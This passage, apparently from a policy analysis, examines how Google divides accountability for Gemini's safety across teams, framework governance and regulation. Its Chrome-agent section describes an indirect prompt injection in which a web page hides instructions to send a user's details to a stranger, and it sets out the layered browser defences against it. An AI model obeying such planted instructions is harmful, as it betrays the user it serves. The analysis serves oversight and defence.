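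The headings in the Argon report's assessment of misuse risks and safeguards don't refer to a decision to accept the remaining risk, or to a body that made one. Under version 3.1 of the framework, the governance function would have had to make that decision before release for any threshold the model had reached.

Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3 Pro and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical capability level (CCL). Version 2.0 of the framework would have required a governance body, perhaps one of the three councils, to approve a response plan. Google replaced that version two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the passage on response plans in version 3.0 does not mention approval. Someone presumably still approved the plan, although the published rules no longer required it.

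### Criticism of the governance section

The most direct critique is *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The reviewer calls the new version a "meaningful improvement" because TCLs prompt Google to act before a risk becomes severe, the security standard puts more emphasis on threats from insiders, and the five steps are easier to follow. The reviewer also tentatively welcomes Google keeping everything in one framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents for complying with regulations.

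But the reviewer finds the governance section thin because it does not specify who makes each decision, how a problem reaches senior staff, "who can block a deployment" or how Google would settle a dispute between its own teams. The CBRN TCL and CCL also differ mainly in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe". Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins, and whoever makes that judgment also decides whether Google has to write a safety case.

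The criticism is fair, although Google has a plausible reason for not naming the responsible bodies. It reorganises often, and a list drawn up in April 2026 might have been out of date by September, when it planned to move its responsibility team. That doesn't explain why Google leaves out the powers those bodies hold. It could state that a release needs the agreement of both the risk assessors and the launch forum, or that an executive of a specified rank settles disputes, without describing its whole organisation chart.

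The researchers who test a model might consider its resistance to jailbreaks too weak for a public launch, while product managers argue that monitoring and account bans will compensate. Trust and Safety might doubt that its enforcement staff could keep up. Google's published procedures would require the governance function to weigh these arguments, but they do not give any team a veto or a right of appeal.

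Outsiders have little power to settle such a dispute either. Google may involve external experts "as needed", and the reviewer notes that Anthropic goes further by promising outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments if that would help make the model safer. The Framework does not require Google to get their approval before release.

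## Where accountability for the model ends and accountability for the product begins

Being accountable for an AI system's safety can mean any of four jobs: writing the rules on what the system may do, testing whether it follows them, approving the launch, or acting if harm appears afterwards. At Google, different groups often hold these jobs, so the group that approved a Gemini model may not be the one that has to suspend a dangerous user.

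Four cases show how Trust and Safety and DeepMind divide the work in practice: a teenager using the Gemini app, a Chrome agent that meets a malicious web page, a person who keeps asking for help with a weapon, and the restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon. Google has stated who is responsible for some of this work. For the rest, the only evidence is indirect, such as who signed an announcement.

### A teenager using the Gemini app

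In its 2026 report, Google promises "heightened protocols and mitigations" for users under 18 but does not describe them. It gave more detail in November 2023, when it opened Bard, Gemini's predecessor, to teenagers. Google had trained Bard to recognise topics unsuitable for younger users and added guardrails against content about illegal or age-restricted substances.

Training falls under accountability for the model, but it does not give the model a user's age. The app has to recognise a teenager's account and apply the right settings. A model that behaves well in every test can therefore still respond inappropriately to a 14-year-old if the app treats the account as an adult's.

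Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, rated the under-13 and teen versions of Gemini "high risk" in September 2025. It concluded that both were essentially the adult product with some safety features added, and that they could still give young people inappropriate material about sex, drugs and alcohol, and unsafe mental health advice. Google replied that it had specific safeguards for under-18s and consulted outside experts. It conceded that some answers had not worked as intended and said it had added protections. It also suspected that some tests involved features unavailable to minors, though it had not seen the questions.

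Google accepted that it had to act but did not say which team acted. The more serious criticism is that it adapted an adult product instead of designing one for children. Filters can block an answer about drugs, but they do much less to change how a chatbot talks to a distressed teenager over several weeks, which depends more on how developers trained the model. Trust and Safety probably wrote the rules for teenagers, given its role in content policy, but Google DeepMind would have to do the retraining. DeepMind now owns both the app and the model, so it can fix both.

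Regulators can ignore these distinctions. Days after the rating, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children.

### A Chrome agent on a malicious page

Suppose a user asks the agent in Chrome to find a cheap hotel, and a page it opens contains hidden instructions to send the user's details to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

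Some of the defences are in the model. Google trains Gemini to ignore such instructions and reports that Gemini 3 got better at this. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of AI agents and their safeguards, also lists extra training to recognise high-stakes actions for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The other defences are in the browser. According to Google, a classifier checks every page the agent sees for hidden instructions. "Agent Origin Sets" restrict the agent to data related to its task, so a hotel search should not give it access to the user's bank account. A model called the User Alignment Critic can veto the agent's actions, and the user confirms sensitive steps.

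The critic is hard to classify as part of the model or part of the product, because it is an AI model but much of its value comes from how Chrome uses it. Nathan Parker of Chrome's security team explained in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) that the critic receives a description of the proposed action, not the raw web page. The hidden text that fooled the agent therefore should not reach the critic. If the critic still approved a bad action, the fault might lie in its own judgement or in the browser's description of the action.

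Google also tests the agent with automated attacks. Security researchers write a varied set of attacks and language models expand on them. Google prioritises those that would affect many users or do serious damage. Parker's post suggests that Chrome's security team designed the browser defences and would lead the response to a new attack, but this is an inference. Google has described its general system of application reviews but has not said who approved the agent's launch.

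A browser team can probably update a classifier faster than a lab can retrain and retest a model, so it makes sense for the browser team to respond first. The confirmation step is less reassuring because, although it gives users control, it also makes them partly responsible for a payment that a misleading page may have led them to approve.

### A user who keeps asking about a weapon

Google trains Gemini to refuse requests for help with dangerous weapons. If a user finds wording that gets past the refusal, a filter outside the model may still block the answer. A model generally evaluates only the current conversation, so one person's attempts across ten conversations can look unrelated. The service can use account records to connect them.

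The Frontier Safety Framework lists account moderation and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) alongside the safeguards trained into the model, but does not assign them to teams. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also covers account enforcement, although banning a user does not change the model. If the governance function approves a model and accepts its remaining risk partly because Google will ban abusers, the soundness of that decision depends on how well Google enforces its rules in the following months.

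Under Google's usage policies for the Gemini API, which lets outside developers build on the models, Trust and Safety detects misuse through automated checks and human review. Google can contact the developer, limit or suspend access, and close the account as a last resort. Trust and Safety probably does the same for the Gemini app, perhaps with tools that Google DeepMind's researchers build.

Cases involving professional attackers also involve the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma* directs readers to the group's February 2026 report on attackers' use of AI, which includes "mitigation actions taken with Google DeepMind". This cooperation is valuable because a change to the model can protect against everyone who tries the same method, whereas a ban removes only one account. The same arrangement would make sense for misuse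 involving weapons.

Accountability becomes harder to trace when the user reaches Gemini through another company's product. Google Cloud tells developers to test their models and lets them adjust how strict its safety filters are. It also says customers "remain responsible" for following its use policies. The other company knows its users, while Google may see only requests from one business account. If ten of those requests are suspicious, Google may not be able to tell whether they came from the same person.

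### The restricted release of Gemini 4

On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now", AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The model went first to a group of cyber defenders. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that these defenders and Google's internal teams were to receive a version without cyber guardrails, since a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of limited use to people who fix vulnerabilities. For these users, Google had to rely on vetting and contracts for some of the protection that technical safeguards provide with everyone else.

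Google had built the access scheme, the Fairwind Program, for earlier models. Flynn (2026) announced its launch on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and more than 650 partners. Google gave priority to governments, national cyber authorities, operators of essential services such as hospitals, energy and banking, and technology platforms that many other businesses depend on. Some of these partners may not have received Argon.

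Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page sets out the conditions:

- Partners may use the models only for defence and research, which can include analysing malware or simulating an attack with permission.
- Only a partner's own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing staff may have access, with individual logins and strong authentication.
- The partner must track which employees use the model and how.
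- It may not share or resell access.

Google also checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct, but does not identify on the programme's page who carries out these background checks. Applicants apply through their Google Cloud account team, but the page belongs to Google DeepMind. Four Flynn, a vice president for security and privacy, announced the programme. In July, Quartz (2026) quoted a joint statement by Flynn and Raluca Ada Popa, DeepMind's Gemini security lead, defending limits on an earlier cyber model. The security leaders therefore probably set the access rules. Somebody other than the account team should do the vetting, because account teams have a commercial reason to want their customers admitted.

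The Framework's review of misuse risk covers only external deployments. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. That is a lot of trust to place in ordinary controls when the model has no cyber guardrails, though Google does know who these users are.

The restriction on Argon lasted 13 days. Google had planned to start the wider release with paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). In the Gemini app, this meant subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan as well as Ultra (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). The same subscribers got the model in AI Mode in Search (Oberoi, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*, 2026).

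Before the wider release, Google said it was strengthening safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse and adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access to models before release. These are good uses of a delay. But Flynn had justified early access as an "adaptation window" in which defenders could repair their systems, and 13 days is a short time for such repairs. Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. When Zorz wrote on 1 October, Google had not said whether anyone had fixed it. However, some defenders had been using 3.8 Flash Cyber for weeks, and the guardrails on the public version should make such flaws harder to exploit.

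A staged release also turns one launch decision into several. A judgement that vetted organisations can use a model safely does not establish that millions of subscribers can, so somebody should have to approve each expansion. The pace of releases makes this demanding. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a still stronger model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities.

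| Case | Writes the rule | Tests | Approves | Acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager in the app | Trust and Safety (inferred) | Google's red teams, including for child safety (stated) | Application review (stated); reviewers unknown | Google (stated); team unknown |
| Agent in Chrome | Chrome security (inferred) | Automated and human attackers at Google (stated) | Application review (stated); reviewers unknown | Chrome security (inferred) |
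| Weapon seeker | Trust and Safety for use policy (inferred) | Google and outside testers (stated) | Launch Review forum for the model (stated) | Trust and Safety for the API (stated) and the app (inferred) |
| Restricted Argon release | Google's security leaders (inferred) | Internal and external red teams (stated) | Launch Review forum (inferred) | Partners track their own staff (stated) |

### What the law requires

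European and Californian rules address responsibility inside AI companies for severe risks from advanced models. They matter for the weapon seeker and Argon, but hardly for the teenager.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google agreed to sign it that month, although Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. The code's safety and security chapter commits companies to define who is responsible for systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It distinguishes four roles:

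- **Oversight** of the whole process, for example by a committee of the board or an independent council.
- **Ownership** of the risk, by executives who run activities such as research or product development.
- **Support and monitoring**, by an executive such as a chief risk officer who does not run those activities.
- **Assurance** that the process works, from internal auditors or outsiders.

Companies may adapt this scheme to their own structure, but they must give the people in these roles enough staff, money and information to do the job.

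Google seems to have written the Framework's governance paragraph with the code in mind, since its claim about clearly allocated responsibilities is very close to the code's wording. But the paragraph does not say who holds the four roles. This omission is not evidence of a breach, because companies that sign the code give their full framework to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary, so the AI Office may have the names.

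Koray Kavukcuoglu is the obvious owner of the risk, since he runs both the models and the app. The planned transfer of the AI responsibility team to global affairs could help Google meet the code's requirement for independent monitoring, because that division does not build models. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, eight weeks before Argon came out. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

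California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows these processes. The law does not require a company to name a committee or an executive, so Google's single paragraph on governance may be enough to comply.

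Two other provisions of SB 53 may have more effect. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. The Framework is probably the document Google relies on under SB 53, and if so, its claim about clearly defined responsibilities has legal weight. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, which would help someone who finds that nobody is responsible for a risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for Google, but a public case would be embarrassing.

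### The case for and against dividing the work

The best argument for dividing responsibility is that the risks need different expertise. A chemist who can judge whether a model's answer would help build a weapon is unlikely to know how a malicious web page attacks a browser, and neither the chemist nor a browser security expert has much experience deciding which accounts to ban. Division also allows people to check one another's work. In *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt a structure common in banking. The teams that build a system manage its risks, a separate risk function supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. Schuett argued that this could expose gaps in a company's risk coverage and help the board supervise management.

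But Schuett's model assigns every role deliberately, whereas Google's division grew partly out of reorganisations. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this danger as the problem of "many hands", where it is difficult to hold anyone responsible for the harm a computer system does because many people contributed to it. At Google, model developers could tolerate a weakness because they expect product teams to add filters, while a product team assumes that an approved model is safe enough. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they would leave the weakness in place.

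The division of responsibility looks strongest in Chrome, where several defences have to fail before an attack succeeds and the browser team can respond without waiting for a new model. It looks weakest when a user is seeking a weapon, because the warning signs may be spread across refusals, filter logs, account records and possibly another company's systems, and each may look minor to the people who see it.

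Giving one senior person responsibility for each serious harm, across the model and all the products that use it, would be a better remedy than merging the teams, which would not solve this and would sacrifice the testers' independence. That person would need the power to demand information from every team and to delay a launch. The EU code takes a similar approach by making particular executives responsible for managing the risk. But its duties apply to the model, so Google would have to voluntarily extend the idea to harms such as bad advice to teenagers.
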